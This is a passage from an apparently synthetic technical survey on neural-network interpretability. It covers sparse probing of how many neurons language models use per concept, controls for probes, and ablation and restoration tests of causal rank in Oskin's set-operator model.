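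After ranking the neurons, researchers fit probes on the top $k$ neurons for $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on, and score each probe on text not used to choose the neurons or fit the weights. They repeat this at every layer with the same tokens.

### An invented example

The following F1 scores are invented. They are for two concepts in one layer of 4,096 neurons. Each concept is present on 20% of the held-out tokens, so flagging every token would score 0.33.

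| Neurons used | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Clause boundary | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

One neuron detects newlines as well as any larger set. The score for clause boundaries keeps rising until the probe uses 32 neurons. Curves from real data are less tidy, so researchers should decide in advance how close a score must be to the best one to count as saturated.

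The required $k$ can be smaller than the number of neurons that carry the concept. In a redundant code, where every neuron is a copy, a probe needs only one. The score can also rise with $k$ even when the added neurons carry nothing new. For example, if 32 neurons carry the same concept with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of about 5.7, which raises the score. One can look for copies by removing the chosen neurons and fitting the probe again.

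The required $k$ is only comparable between layers where large probes do about equally well. If a layer contains almost no information about clause boundaries, its curve is flat from $k = 1$, as it would be for a local code.

### Controls

In the table, the probe with all 4,096 neurons does worse than the one with 64 because it overfits. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs and a bias can match almost any labelling of 4,097 training examples. Real probes show the same effect. In Oskin's set-operator model, the best single unit detected newlines slightly better than the whole block did. Without testing on held-out text, the larger probe would always seem at least as good, and every concept would look distributed.

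Shuffling the labels catches mistakes in the procedure, such as using the test data to choose neurons, because any score above chance must then come from the procedure itself. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used this control with OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, and the probes' accuracy fell to 0.50, the level expected by chance.

A stricter version gives each word a random label that it keeps throughout the data, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues used it in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) to check probes for parts of speech. In BERT, a probe with all 9,984 coordinates reached 96% accuracy on the real labels and about 82% on the random ones. A probe with only the 400 best coordinates still reached 96% on the real labels but 64% on the random ones, so it could memorize much less.

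A third control is to probe the same architecture with random weights, since a wide random layer can make combinations of its inputs readable. Wilam tested whether probes could distinguish a Python construct from the same token in another role, such as "for" in a loop and in a comment. Probes on the neurons of one untrained layer already had a median accuracy of 0.80. In the trained model's residual stream, almost every construct scored above 0.99. The probes had no limit on $k$, and the trained model's scores are too close to the maximum to show which constructs are represented best or in which layers.

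Testing a neuron on a second dataset can reveal that it scored well partly because of how the first was built. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. But in the raw counts, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score. Neuron responses also depend on the text around a concept. When Wilam changed the mix of code around each construct, the pattern of neuron responses shifted by a median of 2.3 times as much as when he drew new examples from the original mix.

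### Sparse probing in seven language models

Gurnee and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind. They tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 6 to 32 layers, all trained on the same text in the same order. The study covered more than 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, capitalization and whitespace, 21 compound words, LaTeX markup, programming languages, natural languages, and facts about people. For each feature and layer, they kept the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means, then fitted probes with one to eight of them. In a further experiment, they reduced the number of neurons, $k$, from 256 to 1.

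At the best layer for each feature, one well-chosen neuron reached an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron. Eight well-chosen neurons reached about 0.90, while eight random ones reached only 0.76. One neuron therefore carries much of the information that a small probe can use, but the average combines very different features and does not show how results vary with depth.

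The evidence about early layers comes from compound words. For "social security", the dataset contained 2,000 passages ending in the phrase and 8,000 with only one of the two words in place, such as "social" followed by another word. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, so by this test $k = 1$ would have been enough. But when Gurnee and colleagues recorded the same neurons on a much larger sample of text, the neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

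Adding up the activations of three neurons from one early layer of the 1-billion-parameter model separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. Each neuron responded to "social security" and to a different set of other phrases, so only "social security" activated all three. This is a distributed code, similar to the one for ANDs of two features. The number of neurons needed also depended on the negative examples, with one enough for near misses but three needed for ordinary text.

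Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the neuron axes matter in these layers. They mixed the activations with random matrices and repeated the search. The 50 best neurons detected compound words better than the 50 best random mixtures, as expected if the model combines a few neurons rather than arbitrary directions.

Larger context was encoded differently, with single neurons responding to French text, Go code or patent documents. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" only if the surrounding code was Go, although many programming languages use that word. Setting the smallest model's French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8% on average and had almost no effect on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron can detect French almost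 perfectly without being the only one that matters.

These findings don't fit a simple rise with depth, since early layers rely mostly on combinations of neurons, and single neurons that detect a concept appear in the middle layers. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Gurnee and colleagues measured activations differently for different concepts. For languages and programming languages, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens before probing, which removes much of the noise. For compound words, they used the activation at a single token. They later checked the language neurons token by token and the separation held up well, but those neurons might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample.

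Their other evidence about depth comes from the weights. Suppose $n$ features never occur together, and a layer stores them as evenly spaced directions $w_i$ in a plane. A ReLU can recover them exactly if

$$\lVert w_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}$$

As the number of features rises from 5 to 20, the length of the directions rises from 1.2 to 4.5 and the bias falls from −0.45 to −19.4. Storing more features this way therefore requires longer weight vectors and more negative biases. In every Pythia model, the product of weight length and bias was much more negative in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest. But the calculation concerns features stored in the residual stream, not features computed by neurons, and they acknowledge that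 something else could cause the same weights. The measure also doesn't work for many current models, because their feed-forward layers have no biases.

Two kinds of features were hard to detect with only a few neurons. The first was whether a factual statement is false. Probes for this kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where they reached 90% accuracy, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that they detected text the model considered unlikely rather than falsehood. The second was whether a token has a particular prefix or suffix. This depends only on the token, so by Oskin's pattern a single unit should represent it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a dedicated neuron is unnecessary because the token's embedding already contains the information.

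### Morphology and syntax

Three years earlier, Durrani and colleagues had compared how many neurons whole linguistic tasks need. Their "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's output, not the feed-forward neurons of Gurnee's study. They joined the outputs of all layers, trained one probe on them, and looked for the smallest set of coordinates that came within half a percentage point of that probe's accuracy. The table gives the results for three transformers.

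| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 |
| Meaning category of a word | 400 | 400 | 716 |
| Division into phrases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 |
| Detailed syntactic category | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 |
| All coordinates | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 |

Syntax needed more coordinates than parts of speech in all three models. In BERT, syntax needed 1,500 coordinates and parts of speech needed 400, or 3.8 times as many for syntax. With a looser tolerance of two points, the numbers fell to 698 and 250, or 2.8 times as many.

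This partly supports the claim that abstract concepts are more spread out, but the tasks also differ in the number of labels. The method selects coordinates for each label, so a task with more labels can need more coordinates for that reason alone. Within a task, Durrani and colleagues found that interjections and the word "to" needed few coordinates, while plural proper nouns needed many. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) similarly reports that articles and months of the year take few neurons to represent, while nouns and events take many.

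One difference between these groups is breadth. There are only twelve months, but "noun" covers thousands of words with little in common. A probe for a broad category may have to add up many neurons that each detect one part of it. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for athletes, for example, they found separate neurons that responded to different sports. A large $k$ can therefore mean that the researcher's category is broader than the model's. Researchers can identify cases like this one by checking whether the chosen neurons are active on different examples, since neurons that jointly encoded a single feature would be active on the same ones.

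Redundancy also complicates the counts. When Durrani and colleagues kept a random fifth of BERT's coordinates and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 28% for parts of speech but only to 71% for detailed syntax. They attribute the difference to redundant information about syntax, the more complex task. For phrase structure, *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) found that 20–30% of the coordinates were enough for full accuracy, and that how they were chosen made little difference.

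In the study, the probe relied most on coordinates from lower layers for parts of speech and from higher layers for detailed syntax, except in BERT, where useful coordinates came from every layer. Because the probe could use all layers at once, these results show where it found information, but not how many coordinates it would have needed at each depth. Layer outputs also have no fixed axes, so a rotation that left a model's predictions unchanged could change all of the study's coordinate counts.

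### What neurons respond to at different depths

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) started from neurons and looked for the patterns that activated them, whereas probing starts from a concept and looks for neurons. They sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and found the 25 passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then described any pattern that recurred in at least three of these passages and marked it as shallow, such as a repeated final word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

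Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In a second test, Geva and colleagues removed the last token from passages that strongly activated neurons. Activations fell less in the upper layers, as one would expect if those neurons depend more on context.

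These results concern what neurons respond to, which can become more abstract without any concept spreading over more neurons. The television neuron even suggests that some abstract concepts have a neuron of their own near the output. But 25 passages can't establish this, because they don't show how much text about television the neuron misses or what else activates it more weakly. The neuron that responded to "prime factors", for example, also responded to unrelated text. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

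An automated version of this approach summarizes each neuron as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, the summaries were accurate in early layers and gradually got worse in later ones, in models that used an uncommon activation function, SoLU. Later neurons might respond to a greater number of unrelated things, or to one thing that a list of token sequences cannot express.

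Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the shift away from tokens is learned. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of Pythia models, both trained and with random weights. A language model then wrote explanations of the SAEs' dictionary entries, and in many settings these explanations scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. Heap and colleagues also measured how evenly each entry's activation was spread over different tokens. Entries became less tied to particular tokens with depth in trained models, but not in random ones. This supports Geva and colleagues' finding with a control that their study lacked, but a dictionary entry can involve any number of neurons.

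### Layer-by-layer results from 2025 and 2026

In *GPT and Prejudice* (2025), Mahran and Simbeck seem to show directly that concepts become more entangled with depth. They trained an eight-layer model on 37 novels by women writers of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and tested it with 665 short prompts labelled for 11 themes such as marriage, wealth and duty. The number of selective "neurons" rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh and 142 in the eighth, and those in deeper layers were less specific to one theme.

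These "neurons" are entries of SAE dictionaries trained on each layer's output, not units of the model. The dictionaries also grow with depth, from 2,688 entries in the first two layers to 4,480 in the last three, but this explains only a small part of the rise, since the selective share still increased from 0.15% to 3.3%. The selection rule is a bigger problem. An entry counted if its activation exceeded 5.0 on between 5 and 150 prompts and it fired more often with some theme than without it. With 11 themes, almost any entry meets the last condition by chance. The count therefore depends mostly on how many entries exceed a fixed threshold, and the model's activations probably grow with depth, since the SAEs' squared error rose thirteenfold from the first layer to the last even though their reconstructions matched the direction of the original activations more closely.

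Mahran and Simbeck measured an entry's specificity by scoring how well it ranked the prompts for each theme, then dividing the difference between its best and second-best scores by the best. Specificity rose from 0.13 in the first layer to 0.41 in the second, then fell to 0.23 by the eighth. The themes also share prompts. "His wife" counts as an example of marriage, of women and of men, so an entry that detects only wives would seem to mix three themes. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether neurons become less selective with depth.

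Other recent work locates concept neurons without measuring how many a concept needs. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) picked the 1,000 units of Llama 3 most selective for each of several personality traits. These units clustered in layers 6–11 and 16–19, but those for agreeableness were already common in the earliest layers. Wilam selected 5% of OpenCoder's 147,456 neurons for each Python construct, and those for the "for" loop were in all 24 layers. Across 16 constructs, removing the selected neurons increased the loss by a median of 0.40 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) more than removing the same number of random neurons, so the selected neurons do affect predictions.

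Because both studies fixed the number of neurons in advance, neither can show that one concept is more spread out than another. Wilam also found that leaving out the last layer changed which layer responded most strongly for 41% of constructs, because neurons in different layers have different scales. Reporting only a concept's best layer, as much probing work does, can therefore give a misleading impression of where in the network the concept is represented.

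### Single tokens, multi-token words and contexts

Distinguishing among features that depend on more than one token resolves part of Oskin's conflict with Gurnee and colleagues. Oskin's definition counts both "social security" and "this passage is French" as abstract. In the Pythia models, a combination of neurons in an early layer represents "social security", while French text can be detected from one neuron in a middle layer.

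Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference by which features occur together. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two phrases that share neurons are never present at once. The model only has to tell them apart, which a combination of neurons makes easy. French, by contrast, occurs together with thousands of other features, and the model has to combine weak evidence for it from many words. Sharing neurons would then cause more errors, and French affects so many predictions that it may justify a neuron of its own. On this account, whether a feature is abstract matters less than whether it occurs with others at the same position.

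If so, the average spread can change with depth without any concept becoming more or less spread out. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every multi-token word needs three neurons and every passage-level context needs one, whatever the layer. If 90% of an early layer's features are multi-token words, the average is 2.8 neurons per feature. If the share is 20% in a middle layer, the average is 1.4. The average could rise again in a late layer with many broad or complex concepts. Gurnee and colleagues' evidence for single neurons comes mainly from the middle of the network, so it does not rule out more spread near the output, where Oskin found it.

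Even after this separation, ordinary models show at best a tendency for token-level features to be local and abstract ones to be distributed. French is an abstract concept, yet one neuron detects it almost alone, while prefixes are token-level features with no such neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence, although this feature resembles the clause boundaries that Oskin describes as spread over many units.

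The claim about depth has had no comparable test. Gurnee and colleagues used the best layer for each feature, Durrani and colleagues let one probe use every layer, and Geva and colleagues never measured the number of neurons per concept. A better test would probe the same concepts at single tokens in every layer of one model, with ordinary text as negatives. It would report the required $k$ separately for single-token features, multi-token words and wider contexts. If the required $k$ rose with depth within each group, a change in the mix of features could not explain the rise.

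## Testing whether a layer's computation is repeated or spread out

Oskin's evidence for a rise with depth comes mainly from ablation, removing part of a model and measuring how much its loss increases. Ablation measures what the model's predictions depend on, whereas a probe can detect a concept where the model never uses it. But ablation alone does not show whether a layer repeats a few results in many units or spreads each result across them. To distinguish the two, Oskin then restored the removed output a few directions at a time.

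### Why removing one unit is not enough

Comparing the loss after removing one unit with the loss after removing all of them doesn't show whether a layer is redundant or distributed. In both kinds of layer, removing any one unit may barely change the loss, while removing all of them increases it a lot. Removing one unit has little effect in a redundant layer because other units hold copies of what it computed, and in a distributed layer because each unit supplies only a small part of each result.

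Later components can also mask the effect of removing earlier ones. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) removed the components that contributed most to a prediction in an ordinary GELU model. The predicted token's score fell by only 42–50% of what the removed components had contributed, because the remaining components changed their outputs in response.

A unit can be a reliable detector even if removing it has little effect on the model. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) describes a neuron, one of 3,072 in its layer, that reliably signals a particular state of the model's processing. Removing it has no effect, because the computation involves the whole layer. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, found something similar in an early version of the set-operator model. One unit in the first layer separated function words such as "the" from content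 words, and removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the direction it tracked from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. Many units carried the feature, so researchers who test only single units will underestimate its importance.

Removing units in groups gives more information, but the results are hard to interpret. In that early model, removing the set-operator units from every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5. Oskin took this as a sign of redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which studies a model of gene activity, infers redundancy from the opposite result. Removing features together did less damage than their separate effects would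 suggest, with a ratio of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Both inferences are reasonable, because the second removal does more damage than the first if one unit is a backup for the other, but can do less if their contributions overlap. Neither result shows whether each unit holds a full copy or only a part.

Components can also cancel each other out. If one unit adds a vector and another subtracts it, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard: every subset that includes the important components should reproduce the model's output. A layer with 1,500 units has far too many subsets to test one by one.

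### Restoring part of a layer's output

Restoration works with the layer's combined output, so nobody has to choose a subset of units. Let $c_t = \sum_j h_{tj}\,w_{\text{out},j}$ be the vector that a group of units adds to the residual stream at token $t$. Stacking these vectors gives a matrix $C$ with one row per token and one column per residual coordinate. A singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

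$$C = \sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

Each $v_k$ is a direction in the residual stream, $u_k$ gives the relative amount of it at each token, and $s_k$ is the overall strength. The first $r$ terms form $C_r$, the closest approximation to $C$ that uses only $r$ directions. The test removes the group's output, adds back $C_r$, and computes the fraction of the damage that this repairs:

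$$\text{restored}(r) = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_r}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss. The effective causal rank is the smallest $r$ that restores most of the loss, for example 95%.

Consider two layers with four units each, observed on four tokens. Each unit writes only to its own residual coordinate, so each column of these matrices is one unit:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&1&1\\ -1&-1&-1&-1\\ -1&-1&-1&-1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

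In $R$, all four units are copies. $D$ is the distributed code from the French example, with plain French in the first row and the three kinds of English text below it. Let the damage be the sum of the squared changes in the output. Removing one unit then costs 4 in either layer, and removing all four costs 16. Restoration separates the two:

| Directions restored | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
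| $R$ (copies) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $D$ (distributed) | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

However, the rank of the output does not show whether the code is distributed. A local code can have a high rank. Suppose each token has its own unit, with the value 2 on that token and 0 on the others. The output matrix is then $2I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This code gives the same results as $D$ in every test above, because $D$ is a rotated version of it. A distributed code can also have a low rank. If the four units of $D$ all wrote along the same vector, their sum would be 4 on plain French and 0 on the other rows. The output would have rank 1, although no unit detects plain French alone.

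Rank therefore counts how many independent directions a layer writes, whether each result comes from one unit or from many. Finding out how many units are involved also requires checking whether any single unit reproduces each result. One unit in the local code matches "this is plain French" exactly, while the best correlation between that feature and any unit in $D$ is 0.58. Oskin measured both rank and single-unit correlations.

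### The set-operator model

The model has 125 million parameters, 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. Oskin trained it for one epoch on web text. Each feed-forward layer computes two lists of operands from its input $x$:

$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and each operand can be read as the degree to which some feature is present. An intersection unit outputs $AB$, and a difference unit outputs $A(1-B)$. For example, if $A$ is 0.9 and $B$ is 0.8, the outputs are 0.72 and 0.18. The two outputs always add up to $A$, so removing the intersection units leaves part of the information about $A$ in the difference units.

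A layer with as many parameters as a standard layer of 3,072 neurons has room for 1,536 pairs of operands, so it has 1,536 intersection units and 1,536 difference units. The values that attention heads move between positions use the same operations.

One of Oskin's training penalties discourages large operand values $v$, and another penalizes $v(1-v)$, which is largest at ½ and zero at 0 and 1. The second penalty caused an unexpected problem. For an operand with mean $\mu$,

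$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}(v)$$

This is zero both for a detector that switches between 0 and 1 and for an operand that is always 0 or always 1. Many operands became constant, and only 2% of the operands in the feed-forward layers still gave clear answers that depended on the input. Oskin fixed this by adding a third penalty, which applies to operands whose variance falls below 0.003.

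Training also diverged after about 16,000 steps in early experiments where the feed-forward layers contained only set operators. The models in *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) therefore kept 50% or 75% of their feed-forward units as ordinary GELU neurons. In the model used for the rank test, each unit instead had a learned gate that mixed its set operation with a GELU, with a gate of 1 meaning a pure set operation. The average gate was 0.81, and only about 20% of units were above 0.9, so most of the "intersection units" in the test were partly GELU neurons. Even so, 78% of the feed-forward operands met Oskin's criterion for a clear detector, which requires more than half of an operand's values to lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance to be at least 0.003.

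### Rank by layer

Removing one intersection unit usually changed the loss by almost nothing. Removing the intersection units from all layers increased it by 0.65 nats, which multiplies perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 1.9. Divided equally among the model's 18,432 intersection units, the increase is 0.000035 nats per unit, so we would expect removing one unit to have a near-zero effect whether the computation is repeated or spread out.

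In the restoration test, four directions restored 95% of the effect at layer 0, while layers 9 and 10 needed about 256. Oskin calls these directions operators. Each operator at layer 0 had a correlation above 0.9 with a single unit, and Oskin estimates that about 180 units shared each one. Operators at layers 9 and 10 combined 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit had a correlation of only 0.4 to 0.7 with the operator. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the operator's variance that this unit accounts for, which is 16–49%. Oskin reports that the rank rose steadily between layer 0 and these later layers, while a "redundancy factor" fell from 183 to 14.

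In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74–90% of the variance in the block's activations, and a single unit reproduced it perfectly. But restoring this pattern alone at layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the loss. Oskin's first attempts to interpret the units ranked them by activation strength and found only this pattern.

Work on compressing models often uses "effective rank" differently, to describe how variance is distributed. *DOTResize* (2025), for example, counts the directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in a layer's output. By this kind of count, with a threshold of 70%, every intersection block in Oskin's model would have rank 1, including those that needed about 256 directions to restore the loss. A layer's variance can therefore be concentrated even if its useful computation is not. In the vision transformer studied in *CORP* (2026), the effective rank of the feed-forward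 activations rarely exceeded 350 out of 3,072 at any depth. This is compatible with a rising causal rank, because the measure doesn't account for which directions the model uses.

### Which features sit on one unit

To find out what the model spreads over many units, Oskin labelled tokens in five surface categories and compared the best intersection unit at layer 10 with the best linear combination of the whole block. The score is AUC, the probability that a token with the feature ranks above one without it, which is 0.5 by chance.

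| Feature | Whole block | Best single unit | Block minus unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| Digit | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Punctuation | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.05 |
| Start of a word | 0.87 | 0.81 | +0.06 |
| Capitalized word | 0.82 | 0.75 | +0.07 |

Oskin concludes that single units represent token-level features. The evidence is strong for newlines and digits, but the whole block scores 5 to 7 points higher than the best single unit for capitalized words, punctuation and word starts. For capitalized words, the best unit misorders 25% of the pairs and the block misorders 18%, which is over a quarter fewer errors. The block makes about a third fewer errors for punctuation and word starts. Overfitting probably explains why the block scores below its own best unit on newlines and digits, and it could also be lowering the block's scores on the other three features.

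The operators that no single unit reproduced seemed different. They responded to structure across several tokens, and their outputs did not correspond to any vocabulary word. The clearest example was active at clause and sentence boundaries, on words such as "But", "If" and "When" and on the punctuation around reported speech. It used 21 units and had a small but real effect on the loss.

### Token features and abstract operators were found differently

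Oskin chose the five token categories in advance and then looked for units that detected them. For the abstract operators, Oskin instead decomposed the layer's output into directions and then looked for a description of each. A direction found this way usually combines many units, even in a layer where every concept has its own unit.

For example, suppose two units each represent one concept, have equal variance and a correlation of 0.2, and write along perpendicular vectors of equal length. The decomposition returns their sum and their difference, because those are the directions of greatest and least variance. Each unit has a correlation of 0.77 with the sum and, in absolute value, 0.63 with the difference. Someone who treated these directions as the layer's operators would conclude that no single unit reproduces either one, even though each concept is represented by a single unit. Oskin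 does not explain how the operators at layers 9 and 10 were derived. If they are directions of this kind, correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 are weak evidence that the concepts themselves are distributed.

It is also debatable whether the clause-boundary operator is abstract. A capitalized "But" or "When" usually starts a sentence, so the token alone is strong evidence of a clause boundary. A fair comparison of abstract and surface features would label clause boundaries in advance with a parser, exclude the words and punctuation marks that signal them, and compare the best unit with the whole block, as for newlines. Oskin's table has five surface categories but no abstract one.

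### How many directions the late layers need

The order in which directions are restored can greatly change the measured rank. Suppose a layer writes along three directions with variances of 100, 9 and 1, and the model's predictions depend only on the third. Restoring the directions from highest to lowest variance recovers nothing until all three are back, so the rank appears to be 3. Restoring the third direction first gives a rank of 1.

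Oskin does not say how the directions were ordered, but calling the rank-1 reconstruction the dominant mode implies that they were ordered by variance. At layer 10, the dominant mode recovers only 3.7% of the loss, so the directions that vary most there are not the most important ones. This makes 256 an upper limit. The true number of important directions could be close to 256, or it could be small if those directions vary little. The full restoration curve would help distinguish these cases, because it should rise gradually if many directions matter and jump suddenly if only a few do. The figure is also approximate, and if the test doubled $r$ at each step, the threshold could be anywhere from 129 to 256. The result for layer 0 is safer, because a better order could only reduce its rank of 4.

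At layer 0, setting the intersection units to zero could do damage even if their outputs never depended on the input. The outputs of set operations are never negative, so these units add some average vector to the residual stream at every token. If later layers have learned to rely on this vector, removing it does damage that a single direction can repair. The high correlations show that the operators at layer 0 vary between tokens, but not that the loss depends on this variation. Replacing the units' output with its average instead of zero would remove the vector's effect from the comparison.

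Oskin describes the redundancy factor as the number of units per operator but does not define it. The obvious formula, the number of units divided by the causal rank, does not fit the reported figures. A factor of 14 with 256 operators would require 3,584 units, but a layer has 1,536 intersection units and only 3,072 hidden units in total. If the factor is 1,536 divided by some other count of operators, that count rises from about 8 to about 110, a much smaller rise than from 4 to 256. Without a definition, the factor's fall from 183 to 14 cannot be separate evidence of a change from repetition to spread. Even the obvious formula would add no evidence, because its result falls automatically when the rank rises.

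### From spread to superposition

Oskin connects the results to superposition, but rank cannot show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The output of a layer that writes to a 768-dimensional stream has rank at most 768, however many features it contains. Three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane have rank 2, the same as two features at right angles. A rank of 256 could come from 256 features that do not overlap, which would use only a third of the available dimensions, or from thousands of overlapping ones.

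A rank of a few hundred may also be normal for the middle or end of a network. Oskin later measured about 170 to 195 effective dimensions in the residual stream through the middle layers of an ordinary model of the same width. That measure depends on variance, so it is not directly comparable with causal rank, but it suggests that a late layer could need many directions just because many are in use in the stream it writes to.

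All the rank results come from one training run, and random differences between runs can be large. Oskin trained eight ordinary GELU models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. The effective dimension of the first five layers was between 98 and 107 in the five models that reached similar quality, and between 30 and 46 in the three worse ones. These models were not part of the rank test, but they show that a failed run can appear to have a much simpler representation.

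Oskin also reports no rank test on an ordinary model, but says all the paper's measurements would work on one. The training penalties encourage units to be decisive, which could affect how the model divides concepts among them. Later measurements suggest that the two kinds of model change differently with depth. Oskin counted the units whose responses were more concentrated on a few tokens than those of 95% of random directions in the same layer. Their typical share was 64% in a set-operator model and 38% in the GELU model. The share stayed roughly level through the body of the network in the models trained for legibility but declined in the GELU model. The decline is consistent with later units responding less to individual tokens, but it does not show that concepts are spread across more units.

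### Repeating the test on an ordinary model

An ordinary model has no separate intersection units, so it is natural to test the whole feed-forward layer. Rotating the residual stream does not change the singular values of the layer's output, so researchers can compare ranks between layers without first aligning their coordinates.

1. Train or obtain several models that differ only in their random seed. Exclude failed runs on the basis of loss, before measuring any ranks. A set-operator model trained on the same data allows a direct comparison, and eight such runs in Oskin's later work all reached the quality of the successful GELU models.

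2. Record each feed-forward layer's output on a large sample of text, and subtract its average. Keep separate text for choosing directions and for measuring the loss.

3. Replace one layer's output with its average and measure the increase in loss. Repeat this with zeros and with outputs taken from other passages. Oskin found that the replacement made little difference when the question was which components a prediction needs, but a great deal when it was which ones are enough to produce it. Restoration asks the second question. If removing a layer barely changes the loss, leave that layer out, because the restored fraction would mostly be noise.

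4. Add back 1, 2, 4, 8 and more directions in order of variance, and plot the whole curve. Then search for the $r$ directions that restore the most loss, for example by gradient descent on the directions themselves, and test them on new text. If the second curve rises much earlier, the first one overstated the rank. Random sets of $r$ directions provide a baseline.

5. Remove the chosen directions from the intact layer as well. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared the effects of disrupting and restoring components and found that they differed by up to 0.39 in layers 20–23, where disruption had the larger effect. A direction that matters in both tests is a safer finding than one that matters in only one.

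6. Look for single units within the directions that matter. Since any rotation of these directions restores the same output, first search for the rotation in which each direction depends on as few units as possible. Then measure how well the best unit reproduces each direction, remove that unit, and repeat the search to find copies.

7. Run k-sparse probes for labelled token-level and abstract concepts in the same layers. For each concept, also remove its direction from the layer's output and compare the damage with that from a random direction of the same size, to check that the model uses what the probe found.

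## Counting and reading the neurons behind a prediction in ordinary models

Oskin's restoration test counts the directions that a layer writes. Other work from 2026 counts neurons in ordinary language models, using two methods. The first keeps only the most active neurons on each token, sets the rest to zero and measures how much the loss rises. The second starts from a single prediction, estimates how much each neuron contributed to it, and looks for the smallest set that reproduces the prediction.

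The two methods can rank the same neurons in opposite orders. Suppose a model must predict either "has" or "have". Neuron A has activation 8 after both singular and plural subjects, while neuron B has activation 2 after plural subjects and 0 after singular ones. Researchers who select the most active neurons will rank A first. Researchers who trace the choice between the two verbs will give A no credit, because its activation is the same after both kinds of subject, although A may help the model predict that a verb comes next.

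### Tracing subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues traced the choice between singular and plural verb forms in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of examples, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and the same phrase with "secretary". Each of four sentence templates has 300 pairs for finding the neurons and 40 for testing them. The quantity to explain, $m$, is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two verb forms.

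They first estimated each neuron's contribution with a standard method, integrated gradients. It moves the neuron's activation from its value in the altered sentence, $v'$, to its value in the original, $v$, and adds up the effect on $m$ along the way:

$$\text{score}(v) = (v - v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,v' + \alpha (v - v')} d\alpha$$

In practice this takes ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can be noisy. A second method, RelP, needs only one pass. It holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their values on the current input, so $m$ depends linearly on each neuron and a single derivative is enough.

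Gated neurons need a correction. With the nonlinear factor frozen at $s$, a neuron computes $h = s\,g\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are the gate product and the input product. Multiplying each factor by its derivative and adding the results gives

$$g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = 2sgu = 2h$$

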